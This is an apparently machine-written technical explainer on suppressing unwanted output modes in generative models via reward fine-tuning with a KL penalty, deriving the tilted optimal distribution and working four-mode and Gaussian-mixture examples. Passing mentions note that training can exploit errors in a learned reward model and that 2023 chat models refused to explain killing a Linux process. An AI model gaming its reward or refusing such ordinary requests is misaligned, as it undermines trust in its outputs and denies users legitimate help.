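# Suppressing unwanted modes by reward fine-tuning: what is removed and what happens to the rest of the distribution

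## Background: generative models, modes and reward fine-tuning

A generative model is a program, now almost always a neural network, that produces new examples of some kind of data, such as images, text or robot movements. Reward fine-tuning adjusts such a model after its main training. A scoring function rates the model's outputs, and further training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use it to improve quality, and also to stop a model from producing unwanted outputs by giving them a low score. Because probabilities must add up to one, any probability the unwanted outputs lose goes to other outputs. The penalty alone does not determine which of the others gain probability, or whether some of them lose it as well.

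### Distributions and modes

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes deep generative models as neural networks that learn a probability distribution over high-dimensional data. The distribution gives every possible output a probability, or a density if outputs vary continuously, as pixel values do. Sampling from the model means drawing a random output from that distribution. If the model takes a prompt, each prompt has its own distribution. Developers mostly see samples rather than the distribution itself, since some classes of model provide no direct way to compute the probability of a given output.

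The simplest picture of a mode comes from a mixture of Gaussians. A Gaussian is the familiar bell curve, or in two dimensions a round hill. To sample from a mixture of K of them, one picks cluster k with probability $w_k$ and then draws a point from the bell curve centred at $\mu_k$, so that the density of the whole is

$$p(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\mathcal{N}(x;\mu_k,\sigma^2 I).$$

A plot of a few thousand samples shows K clouds of points. Each cloud is a mode, a region where the distribution concentrates probability. In statistics textbooks, "mode" means the peak itself. In work on generative models, the word usually means the whole region around the peak, and the probability of the mode is the total probability in that region, here very nearly $w_k$. The clouds are separate modes only if they are far enough apart. In one dimension, two equally weighted bell curves of the same width merge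 into a single peak when their centres are within two standard deviations of each other.

For images and text, modes are kinds of output. For the prompt "a farm animal", pictures of cows might form one mode and pictures of sheep another. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a text example in which a model can reply to someone panicking about tomorrow's presentation either bluntly (practise, sleep, stop overthinking it) or warmly, with sympathy before the advice. Researchers find such groups by collecting many answers to one question and sorting them by meaning, so the number of modes depends partly on how finely they sort. The blunt and warm replies are two modes when sorted by tone, but perhaps only one when sorted by content.

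### How the models produce a sample

An autoregressive model, the usual kind for text, generates its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, draws one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these conditional probabilities, $p(x)=\prod_i p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$, so it is easy to compute exactly. A few early tokens can largely determine which mode an answer belongs to. For example, after an opening such as "I'm sorry, but", most continuations are refusals.

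Diffusion models are commonly used to generate images. During training, as Lai and colleagues explain, a fixed process adds more and more noise to real examples, and the network learns to reverse this process. To make a new image, the sampler starts with pure random noise and removes a little at each step, though the standard version also adds some fresh randomness along the way. Coarse structure appears before fine detail, so the broad kind of image tends to be settled early.

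A flow model also turns noise into data, but along a smooth path with no randomness after the start. The network has learned a velocity field, which gives the direction and speed of movement at each point and time. In *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024), Lipman, Havasi and colleagues generate a sample by drawing a point from the noise distribution and solving the differential equation that the velocity field defines. A computer does this in N small steps, and *Image Generation Models* (2026) gives the update at each step as $x \leftarrow x + \tfrac{1}{N}v(x,t)$. Because the starting noise determines the result, the probability of a mode equals the share of starting noise that the flow carries into it. Lipman and colleagues treat diffusion models as part of the flow-matching family.

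Fine-tuning changes mode probabilities indirectly, by changing next-token probabilities, denoising steps or velocities, because none of these models has a parameter that sets the probability of a mode.

### Fine-tuning with a reward

Reward fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model and keeps an unchanged copy as the reference model. A reward function gives each output a number. This function may be a second network trained on human preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a program that checks a mathematical answer, or a classifier that detects a forbidden kind of image. At each training step, the current model produces a batch of samples, the reward function scores them, and an update to the model's weights makes higher-scoring samples more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. Researchers call this on-policy training because the samples come from the current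 model, the "policy" in reinforcement learning terms.

Many of the algorithms rest on one identity, which Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, apply to image generators:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r(x)]=\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $b$ for a baseline, typically the average score of the batch. The update shifts the weights to make outputs that score above the baseline more probable and outputs that score below it less probable. A penalty on an unwanted mode makes its samples score below average, so the update lowers their probability.

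According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 penalize the model for moving away from the reference model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this penalty is used because a learned reward model has errors that training could exploit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that without the penalty, training can collapse onto a narrow set of high-scoring responses. Many developers of reasoning models have nevertheless dropped it, partly because their rewards are harder to exploit and partly to let the model explore further.

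### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions $q$ and $p$ over a set of outcomes it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

the average, over samples from $q$, of how much more probable $q$ makes them than $p$ does on a logarithmic scale. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is not a true distance, because swapping $q$ and $p$ changes the answer.

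Suppose a reference model answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and a tuned model answers "yes" with probability 0.99 and "no" with probability 0.01. The reverse KL divergence averages over the tuned model's samples:

$$0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.5}+0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.5}\approx 0.64.$$

The forward KL divergence averages over the reference model's samples:

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01}\approx 1.61.$$

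If the tuned model drops "no" entirely, the reverse divergence rises only to $\ln 2\approx 0.69$, while the forward divergence becomes infinite. In general, deleting an outcome makes only the forward divergence infinite. The reverse divergence becomes infinite when the tuned model produces something to which the reference model gives probability zero.

Pretraining by maximum likelihood minimises the forward divergence from the data to the model, which, as Lai and colleagues point out, forces the model to put probability wherever the data has any. Unwanted outputs in the training data therefore tend to appear in the pretrained model too. Fine-tuning normally uses the reverse divergence, which imposes only a finite penalty when the model drops a mode. Fine-tuning can therefore remove an unwanted mode completely, but it can also remove wanted ones.

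The direction of the divergence alone does not determine which modes a large neural network keeps, so such losses cannot simply be attributed to the reverse divergence. Textbooks often call the reverse divergence "mode seeking" and the forward divergence "mass covering", which is accurate when the approximating distribution is too simple for its target. For example, if a single bell curve is fitted to a target with two humps, minimizing the reverse divergence places the curve on one hump, while minimizing the forward divergence spreads it across both. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, ran this comparison and then repeated it with a flexible distribution that could take any shape. With the flexible distribution, minimizing either divergence recovered the full target. Large neural networks are closer to this case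 than to the single bell curve.

With reward and divergence in hand, the standard objective is short. Fine-tuning looks for the distribution $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[R(x)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $R$ is the reward, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model's distribution and $\beta$ is the regularisation strength. A large $\beta$ keeps the tuned model near its starting point, and a small one leaves it freer to chase reward. The same expression appears in GX-Chen and colleagues for language and chemistry models and in Passaro and colleagues for image models. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) states it for outputs of any kind, with the pretrained model's own samples defining the reference. In language models the penalty is easy to estimate: *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes charging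 each token $\beta$ times the difference between its log-probabilities under the tuned and the reference model, while the reward itself usually arrives only at the end of the answer. The objective has an exact solution, the tilted distribution, which multiplies the reference probabilities by $\exp(R/\beta)$ and renormalises them.

### Suppression and collapse

Mode suppression intentionally lowers an unwanted mode's probability, whereas mode collapse is the unintended loss of wanted modes. The term "mode collapse" is familiar from earlier work on generative adversarial networks, and *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses it for aligned language models that increasingly prefer a narrow set of responses over the wider range of plausible ones. Passaro and colleagues show mode collapse in images generated from several random seeds for the prompt "A zebra to the right of a fire hydrant". The model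 tuned with an existing method produced less varied images than the one tuned with an added penalty on changes in the output distribution.

*Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (2026) shows collapse more clearly, using a navigation task on a plane with four goals, each at the centre of a Gaussian bump of reward. The pretrained policy reached all four goals. After the rewards changed, fine-tuning with an existing method, DPPO, left it reaching only some of them. The paper's proposed method kept all four, which suggests that losing goals was not an inevitable result of the new rewards.

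Some rewards make dropping modes optimal. *MIRO* (2025) gives the example of a mixture of K equally weighted Gaussians, with a reward that falls with squared distance from the first centre. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the optimal distribution discards every Gaussian but the first. A reward that favours one mode therefore has a different effect from one that penalises one mode, even though both enter the same objective.

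In real systems the two effects can be hard to tell apart. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a finding by Liu that, after preference training, 40 to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA produce answers in a single cluster of meaning. TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often get wrong, so some of the lost clusters may have been false answers, and losing those would count as suppression. The percentage alone does not distinguish lost false answers from lost true ones.

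Refusals raise the same difficulty, because useful answers can disappear along with dangerous ones. Lambert recalls chat models from 2023 that declined to explain how to kill a Linux process, apparently because of the word "kill". He cautions against blaming the training method for these refusals, since system prompts and the developers' guidelines for the training data also shaped the behaviour.

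A penalty has therefore worked if it removes the unwanted mode and leaves the wanted modes intact. Leakage measures the first, as the probability that the tuned model still gives to the unwanted mode. Coverage describes the second, and includes both whether each wanted mode is still present and whether the wanted modes keep their relative proportions. The proportions can matter in their own right. *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (2025), for example, fine-tunes a diffusion model of a one-dimensional Gaussian mixture specifically to correct them.

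### A four-mode example

Our running example is a reference model with four modes, A, B, C and D, which have probabilities 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. B is the unwanted mode. Deleting B leaves a total probability of 0.70, and dividing the other three probabilities by 0.70 gives the filtered distribution: A 0.571, C 0.286 and D 0.143. The ratio of A to C to D is 4 : 2 : 1 both before and after. The table compares the filtered distribution with two other possible results of fine-tuning.

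| Mode | Reference model | B deleted, rest rescaled | B cut to 0.03, rest rescaled | Everything on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.571 | 0.554 | 1 |
| B (unwanted) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.030 | 0 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.286 | 0.277 | 0 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.143 | 0.139 | 0 |

Reducing the probability of B to 0.03 leaves some leakage but perfect coverage. Putting all the probability on A removes B completely but also removes C and D, so anyone who checked only for B would call it a success.

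Keeping the reference proportions is one possible standard for the wanted modes, but there are others. GX-Chen and colleagues call a solution multimodal when all high-reward samples have high probability, and by that measure D's probability of 0.143 might seem too low if D is as good as A. Their standard suits a search for new solutions. The reference proportions are the natural baseline for judging how a penalty on B affected the rest of the distribution, because penalizing B is no reason to change them.

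The example also shows that the KL term is the only reason the objective is higher for filtering out B than for collapsing onto A. Let the reward be −1 for B and 0 for everything else, treat each mode as a single outcome, and set $\beta$ to 0.1. The reference model has an expected reward of −0.30 and no divergence, so its objective value is −0.30. Filtering out B raises the expected reward to 0 and multiplies the probability of every remaining mode by 1/0.7, so the reverse divergence is $\ln(1/0.7)\approx 0.357$ and the objective value is about −0.036. Putting all the probability on A also gives an expected reward of 0, but the divergence is $\ln(1/0.4)\approx 0.916$ and the objective value is about −0.092. If $\beta$ were zero, both distributions would have an objective value of 0.

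## What the ideal tilted distribution does to each mode

In the four-mode example, filtering out B gives a higher objective value than collapsing onto A. The optimum is the tilted distribution, which scores slightly higher still and keeps a trace of B. Its formula gives the probability of each mode after ideal fine-tuning, so a developer can calculate in advance whether a given reward and $\beta$ would remove only the unwanted mode or also damage the others. Real training may miss this optimum, but better training will not restore a wanted mode that the optimum itself lacks.

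### Deriving the optimum

The objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the reverse KL divergence. Both are averages over the tuned model's samples, so they combine into one:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[R(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}\right].$$

Since $R(x)=\beta\log\exp(R(x)/\beta)$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\exp(R(x)/\beta)}\right].$$

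The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Dividing it by its sum $Z$ gives the tilted distribution,

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x)}{\beta}\right),\qquad Z=\sum_x \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x)}{\beta}\right),$$

and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two distributions agree, so $\pi^*$ is the only maximizer, with value $\beta\log Z$. The value at any other distribution is lower by $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$.

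*Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) gives the derivation in this compact form. It then applies the result to a generator's starting noise, making noise that leads to high-reward outputs more probable while leaving the generator unchanged. In *Reward Score Matching*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) state the optimum for diffusion and flow models, where the same kind of tilt holds at every noise level. For a partly denoised sample, the tilt uses a value function instead of the reward. This function reflects the final reward to expect from that point.

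Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, $\exp(R/\beta)$ is the evidence, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. For example, if the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and $\beta$ is 1, the tilted distribution is exactly the reference distribution conditional on the text being inoffensive. Korbak and colleagues use this reading to distinguish choosing the wrong target distribution from choosing the right one and approximating it badly. This section is about the target.

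### Comparing two outputs

$Z$ is a sum over all possible outputs, which nobody can compute for a large model. It cancels, however, when one divides the probability of one output by that of another. GX-Chen and colleagues build their analysis on the resulting log-ratio formula:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(x_1)}{\pi^*(x_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_2)}+\frac{R(x_1)-R(x_2)}{\beta}.$$

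Ideal fine-tuning thus changes the ratio of two outputs' probabilities by a factor that depends only on $\beta$ and the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, the ratio stays at its reference value for any $\beta$. A penalty on B alone therefore leaves the proportions of A, C and D relative to one another unchanged.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the equal-reward case by training a distribution over 100 tokens that could take any shape. Two groups of tokens earned the same high reward, but one was 15 times as probable as the other under the reference distribution. After training, the ratio was still 15. Lowering $\beta$ does not raise the rarer group's probability relative to the other's. This is a drawback by the paper's standard of multimodality, but it is the desired behaviour when the aim is only to remove one mode.

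An appendix to *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves the same point in a setting even closer to mode suppression. The model chooses among $K$ equally good options and one bad one, and is trained by policy gradient with a KL penalty. If training converges, the good options keep exactly their initial proportions. This result goes slightly further than the formula for the optimum because it describes where training settles, but the proof uses a table of probabilities rather than a neural network.

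Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change the optimal distribution, because only differences in reward matter. In a model that takes prompts, this holds for each prompt separately, since each has its own distribution and its own tilt. If all of the reference model's answers to a prompt belong to the unwanted mode, they all receive the same penalty, which cancels, so the optimum for that prompt is the reference model unchanged. A penalty can only shift probability towards answers that the reference model already gives.

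The formula extends from single outputs to whole modes by summation. If mode $k$ has reference probability $w_k$, its tilted probability is

$$w_k^*=\frac{w_k}{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\!\left[\exp(R(x)/\beta)\mid x\in k\right].$$

When the reward is constant within the mode, the average is $\exp(R_k/\beta)$. Tilting then multiplies the probability of every output in the mode by the same factor, so the mode's total probability changes while the relative probabilities of its outputs stay the same.

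### A finite penalty on one mode

Let the penalised mode have reference probability $w$, and let its reward lie $\Delta$ below the common reward of all the others. Its odds, meaning its probability divided by that of everything else, fall by a factor of $e^{-\Delta/\beta}$:

$$\frac{w^*}{1-w^*}=\frac{w}{1-w}\,e^{-\Delta/\beta}.$$

In the four-mode example $w$ is 0.30 and $\Delta$ is 1. The table gives the tilted distribution at several values of $\beta$.

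| $\beta$ | Factor $e^{-1/\beta}$ | A | B (unwanted) | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.494 | 0.136 | 0.247 | 0.123 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.540 | 0.055 | 0.270 | 0.135 |
| 0.2 | 0.0067 | 0.570 | 0.003 | 0.285 | 0.142 |
| 0.1 | 0.000045 | 0.571 | 0.00002 | 0.286 | 0.143 |

A, C and D stand in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1 in every row, so coverage is perfect. Leakage falls quickly as $\beta$ decreases, because halving $\beta$ squares the suppression factor. At $\beta=0.1$ the model would produce B about once in 50,000 samples.

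B never disappears completely. Each unit of probability moved out of B gains the same reward, but the increase in divergence per unit grows without limit as B's probability approaches zero. Below some probability, removing more of B therefore lowers the objective. At $\beta=0.5$ that probability is 0.055, where the tilted distribution has an objective value of about −0.150, against −0.178 for the filtered distribution.

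*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) proves the general statement that if the reference model gives every output some probability and rewards are finite, the optimum also gives every output some probability. The paper describes training one language model to write faulty reasoning steps and another to catch them, and it presents this result as a guarantee against mode collapse. The guarantee is weak, because a positive probability can still be far too small for anyone to see the output. The paper's settings are a KL weight of 0.01 and an entropy bonus, a reward for spreading probability widely, with the same weight. At the corresponding optimum, if two outputs start out equally probable and their expected payoffs differ by 1, the one with the higher payoff becomes about $5\times10^{21}$ times as probable as the other.

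That number comes from a more general formula in the appendix of GX-Chen and colleagues. With an entropy bonus of weight $\eta$, the optimum is proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)}\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x)}{\beta+\eta}\right).$$

An entropy bonus lowers the exponent on the reference probability below one. This flattens the reference distribution, so the proportions of the wanted modes change even when their rewards are equal. If the two weights are the same and each mode counts as a single outcome, the ratio of A to C to D changes from 4 : 2 : 1 to about 2 : 1.4 : 1. Penalizing B does not require this change, though a developer who wants more variety may welcome it.

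### Complete removal and what it costs

An infinite penalty on the unwanted mode sets $\exp(R/\beta)$ to zero there, so the tilted distribution equals the filtered distribution at any $\beta$. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never produce a curse word but may otherwise behave normally. The target distribution multiplies the reference probability of each text by 0 if it contains a curse word and by 1 if it does not, then renormalises.

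The KL cost of complete removal depends only on how much probability the unwanted mode had. For any distribution $q$ that gives the mode no probability,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=-\ln(1-w)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{filt}}),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{filt}}$ is the filtered distribution. The first term on the right is unavoidable. The second measures unnecessary damage to the wanted modes, and it is zero only for the filtered distribution. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025), a paper on training language models with automatic answer checkers, uses this property to justify the filtered distribution as its target: of all the distributions that always answer correctly, it is the closest to the reference model in reverse KL divergence.

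Removing B requires a KL divergence from the reference model of at least 0.357 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms, as calculated earlier. Putting everything on A gives a divergence of 0.916 nats, which is 0.560 more than removing B requires. The minimum is only 0.010 nats for removing a mode with a probability of 0.01, but 2.30 nats for one with a probability of 0.90. Someone who draws from the reference model and discards every B needs on average $1/(1-w)$ draws for each sample kept, and the minimum KL divergence is the natural logarithm of that number.

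As $\beta$ approaches zero with a finite penalty, the tilted distribution approaches the reference distribution restricted to the outputs with the highest reward. If all outputs outside B share the highest reward, the limit is again the filtered distribution. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* notes this limit for rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a single output has the highest reward, the limit puts all probability on that output, which is the case *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) describes for image models.

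Setting $\beta$ to exactly zero differs from letting it shrink, because at zero the objective no longer determines how tied outputs share the probability. Korbak and colleagues point out that neither better exploration nor a more accurate reward would prevent the resulting collapse, because it comes from maximising expected reward alone.

These results all assume that the reward identifies the unwanted mode without error. If the reward instead comes from a classifier that misses 1% of B, the missed outputs receive the same reward as A, C and D. Their probability relative to those modes therefore doesn't change, and B's total probability cannot fall below about 0.0043 however small $\beta$ becomes. At $\beta=0.1$, that is about 200 times the leakage with a perfect classifier, and nearly all the remaining B outputs are ones the classifier misses. False positives reduce coverage of the wanted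 modes. If the classifier wrongly flags 5% of A, a strong penalty removes that part of A and lowers the ratio of A to C from 2 to 1.9. If it wrongly flags all of D, perhaps because D is rare and slightly resembles B, the penalty removes D along with B.

### A forward-KL penalty

The tilt is exponential because the regulariser is the reverse KL divergence. In the later conference version of their paper, GX-Chen and colleagues stress that the target depends on the type of regulariser as well as its strength, the reward and the reference model. Developers sometimes use the forward KL divergence by accident. GX-Chen and colleagues mention that GRPO, a popular training algorithm for language models, may in practice estimate the forward divergence although its designers meant to use the reverse one.

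With a forward-KL penalty, the objective is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(x)]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. The part of the divergence that depends on $\pi$ is $-\sum_x\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\log\pi(x)$. Adding a Lagrange multiplier $\Lambda$, which makes the probabilities sum to one, and setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(x)$ to zero gives

$$R(x)+\beta\,\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}{\pi(x)}-\Lambda=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi(x)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}{\Lambda-R(x)}.$$

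$\Lambda$ must be larger than the highest reward, and one usually has to find it numerically. In the four-mode example it solves

$$\frac{0.7\,\beta}{\Lambda}+\frac{0.3\,\beta}{\Lambda+1}=1,$$

which gives $\Lambda\approx0.392$ at $\beta=0.5$ and $\Lambda\approx0.072$ at $\beta=0.1$. B then keeps a probability of 0.108 and 0.028 respectively, where the reverse-KL optimum leaves 0.055 and 0.00002.

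Under the forward penalty, A, C and D still keep their reference proportions, because their equal rewards give them the same denominator. B shrinks more slowly than under the reverse penalty. For small $\beta$ its probability is roughly $\beta w/\Delta$, so reducing $\beta$ tenfold reduces that probability about tenfold. To match the 0.00002 that the reverse penalty achieves at $\beta=0.1$, the forward penalty would need a $\beta$ of about 0.000065. It cannot remove a mode completely, because doing so would make the forward divergence infinite.

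GX-Chen and colleagues show in their appendix that the forward penalty does not directly penalize outputs that the reference model never produces. If some of those outputs have a higher reward than anything the reference model does produce, the optimum can give them probability. A reverse-KL optimum cannot, because it multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor, which leaves zero at zero. With a pure penalty, where everything outside B has the same reward, the forward optimum also stays within the outputs that the reference model can produce.

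### When the wanted modes have different rewards

A classifier that returns only "forbidden" or "allowed" gives all wanted outputs the same reward, but a reward model trained on human preferences scores some acceptable pictures slightly above others. The log-ratio formula applies to these small differences exactly as it applies to the penalty on B.

GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with $\beta=0.001$, which they describe as a commonly used value. Two outputs that start out equally probable but differ in reward by 0.1 end up with probabilities that differ by a factor of $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$. The less rewarded output effectively vanishes, although nobody penalised it. Under a forward-KL penalty with the same numbers, the ratio would be only about 200 if the two modes shared all the probability. The less rewarded mode would still lose most of its probability, but it would keep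 about half a per cent, enough to turn up in samples.

To see how suppression turns into collapse, suppose the reward for mode D in the four-mode example rises from 0 to 0.1 and the other rewards stay the same. The ideal distribution is then as follows.

| $\beta$ | A | B (unwanted) | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.524 | 0.053 | 0.262 | 0.160 |
| 0.1 | 0.459 | 0.00002 | 0.229 | 0.312 |
| 0.05 | 0.299 | below $10^{-9}$ | 0.149 | 0.552 |
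| 0.02 | 0.026 | below $10^{-23}$ | 0.013 | 0.961 |

At $\beta=0.1$, B is already down to one sample in tens of thousands, so suppressing it further has no practical benefit. Lowering $\beta$ to $0.02$ mainly moves probability from A and C to D.

D overtakes A somewhere between the second and third rows. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the crossing point from the log-ratio formula. Two outputs are equally probable when $\beta$ equals the difference in their rewards divided by the difference in their log reference probabilities. For D and A this is $0.1/\ln 4\approx0.072$. In the paper's simulation, the mode that was more common in the reference distribution had a reward of 0.75 and the rarer one had a reward of 1.0. The formula gave a crossing at $\beta\approx0.132$, and the more probable mode in the trained distribution did switch between $\beta=0.15$ and $\beta=0.10$. The paper also uses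 this condition to adjust the rewards of good outputs so that all of them become equally probable, a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation.

### The usable range of $\beta$

Lowering $\beta$ suppresses B more strongly but also magnifies differences among the wanted modes. Suppressing B enough therefore sets an upper bound on $\beta$, and protecting the wanted modes sets a lower bound. These bounds are this report's own derivation and use only the log-ratio formula.

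Let $\delta$ be the spread of rewards among the wanted modes, from lowest to highest, and let $\Delta$ be the gap between the lowest of them and the unwanted mode. Suppose that the ratio of the unwanted mode to any wanted mode must fall at least to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its reference value. The worst case is the wanted mode with the lowest reward, so this requires $e^{-\Delta/\beta}\le\varepsilon$. Suppose also that the ratio between any two wanted modes may change by at most a factor $\rho$. The worst case is the pair with the highest and lowest rewards, which requires $e^{\delta/\beta}\le\rho$. Taking logarithms and solving for $\beta$ gives

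$$\frac{\delta}{\ln\rho}\;\le\;\beta\;\le\;\frac{\Delta}{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

Some value of $\beta$ satisfies both conditions only if

$$\frac{\delta}{\Delta}\le\frac{\ln\rho}{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

For a thousandfold suppression ($\varepsilon=0.001$) and at most a twofold distortion ($\rho=2$), the right-hand side is $0.693/6.908$, or about 0.10, so the rewards of the wanted modes may differ by at most about a tenth of the penalty gap. A millionfold suppression with the same tolerance halves this limit to 0.05. A thousandfold suppression that changes the wanted proportions by no more than 10% lowers the limit to about 0.014.

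The example with the bonus for D, where $\delta=0.1$ and $\Delta=1$, only just passes the twofold test, with usable values of $\beta$ from 0.1443 to 0.1448. At $\beta=0.1445$ the ideal distribution gives A 0.500, C 0.250, D 0.250 and B 0.0004, so D has doubled relative to A and C.

The bounds also show that lowering $\beta$ is a poor way to strengthen suppression when the wanted modes have different rewards. The tilted distribution depends on $R$ and $\beta$ only through their ratio $R/\beta$, so dividing $\beta$ by three has the same effect as tripling every reward, which also triples the differences among the wanted modes. Tripling only the penalty on B increases $\Delta$ without changing $\delta$. In the example, a reward of −3 for B widens the usable range of $\beta$ to 0.144–0.434. At $\beta=0.4$, the ratio of B to A would then fall by a factor of about 1,800, while D would gain only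 28% relative to A.

The more common the unwanted mode was to begin with, the stronger the suppression must be. A thousandfold reduction in the odds brings B's probability from 0.30 to about 0.0004. The same reduction applied to a mode with a reference probability of 0.90 leaves about 0.009, because its odds started at 9 to 1. Reaching a leakage of 0.001 in that case would take a reduction of about 9,000-fold.

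Passaro and colleagues report that the KL penalty had a limited effective range in their experiments with image generators on composing scenes and rendering legible text. Beyond that range, stronger regularisation slowed training, limited the improvement in reward or made training unstable. The formula for the optimum does not account for training instability, so the range available in practice may be narrower than the one calculated here.

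### Rewards that vary smoothly

So far the reward has been constant within each mode. Many rewards, such as an aesthetic score for images, vary continuously over the whole output space, so they also change what a mode contains.

The effect of the tilt can be computed exactly for a Gaussian mode with a linear reward. Let the mode have centre $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, and let the reward be $R(x)=a\cdot x+c$. Multiplying the Gaussian density by $\exp(R(x)/\beta)$ and completing the square gives another Gaussian of the same width. Its centre moves to $\mu+\sigma^2a/\beta$, and its weight is multiplied by a factor proportional to $\exp(a\cdot\mu/\beta)$. The remaining factors are the same for all modes of equal width, so they cancel when the weights are normalised.

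Lee and colleagues use such a case as a test problem because the answer is known in closed form. Their reference distribution is an equally weighted mixture of three unit-variance Gaussians in the plane, centred at $(3,-\sqrt3)$, $(-3,-\sqrt3)$ and $(0,2\sqrt3)$. The reward is half the horizontal coordinate plus 3, and $\beta$ is 1. The added 3 cancels, and the weights change in proportion to $e^{1.5}$, $e^{-1.5}$ and 1, respectively.

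| Gaussian | Centre in the reference model | Weight in the reference model | Centre after tilting | Weight after tilting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | $(3,-1.73)$ | 0.333 | $(3.5,-1.73)$ | 0.79 |
| Top | $(0,3.46)$ | 0.333 | $(0.5,3.46)$ | 0.18 |
| Left | $(-3,-1.73)$ | 0.333 | $(-2.5,-1.73)$ | 0.04 |

Suppose a developer chose this reward to suppress the left-hand mode. That mode shrinks to about an eighth of its former weight, but the top mode also loses almost half of its weight, and all three clusters move half a unit to the right. These other changes occur because the reward is lower on the left generally, not only at the left-hand mode.

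No choice of $\beta$ fixes this. The rewards at the right-hand, top and left-hand centres are 4.5, 3 and 1.5, so the gap between the two wanted modes and the gap between the top and left-hand modes are both 1.5. With $\delta/\Delta=1$, the left-hand mode shrinks relative to the top one by the same factor as the top one does relative to the right-hand one. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 would leave the right-hand mode with nearly all the weight and move every centre by 5 units. The right-hand cluster would then sit five standard deviations from its original position, where the reference model almost never produces a sample.

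A step-shaped penalty avoids most of these problems. The three centres are 6 units apart, so a boundary halfway between two of them is three standard deviations from each. If the penalty covers only the points closer to the left-hand centre than to the other two, it covers about 0.1% of each wanted cluster. The wanted clusters keep their equal weights and, apart from that 0.1%, their shape and position.

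Smooth rewards can also make the ideal target look like a training failure. *Weighted Adjoint Matching* (2026) reports an experiment with four equally weighted Gaussians at $(\pm4,\pm2)$, each with variance 0.25, and a reward equal to the sum of the two coordinates. The fine-tuning method adjoint matching quickly collapsed to the top-right mode. But at $\beta=1$, the tilted distribution already gives that mode a probability of 0.982, the bottom-right mode 0.018, and the two left modes 0.0003 combined. At that strength, a method that matched its target perfectly would appear to have lost three of the four modes. For the top-right mode to be at most twice as probable as the bottom-right one, $\beta$ would have to be at least $4/\ln2$, or about 5.8.

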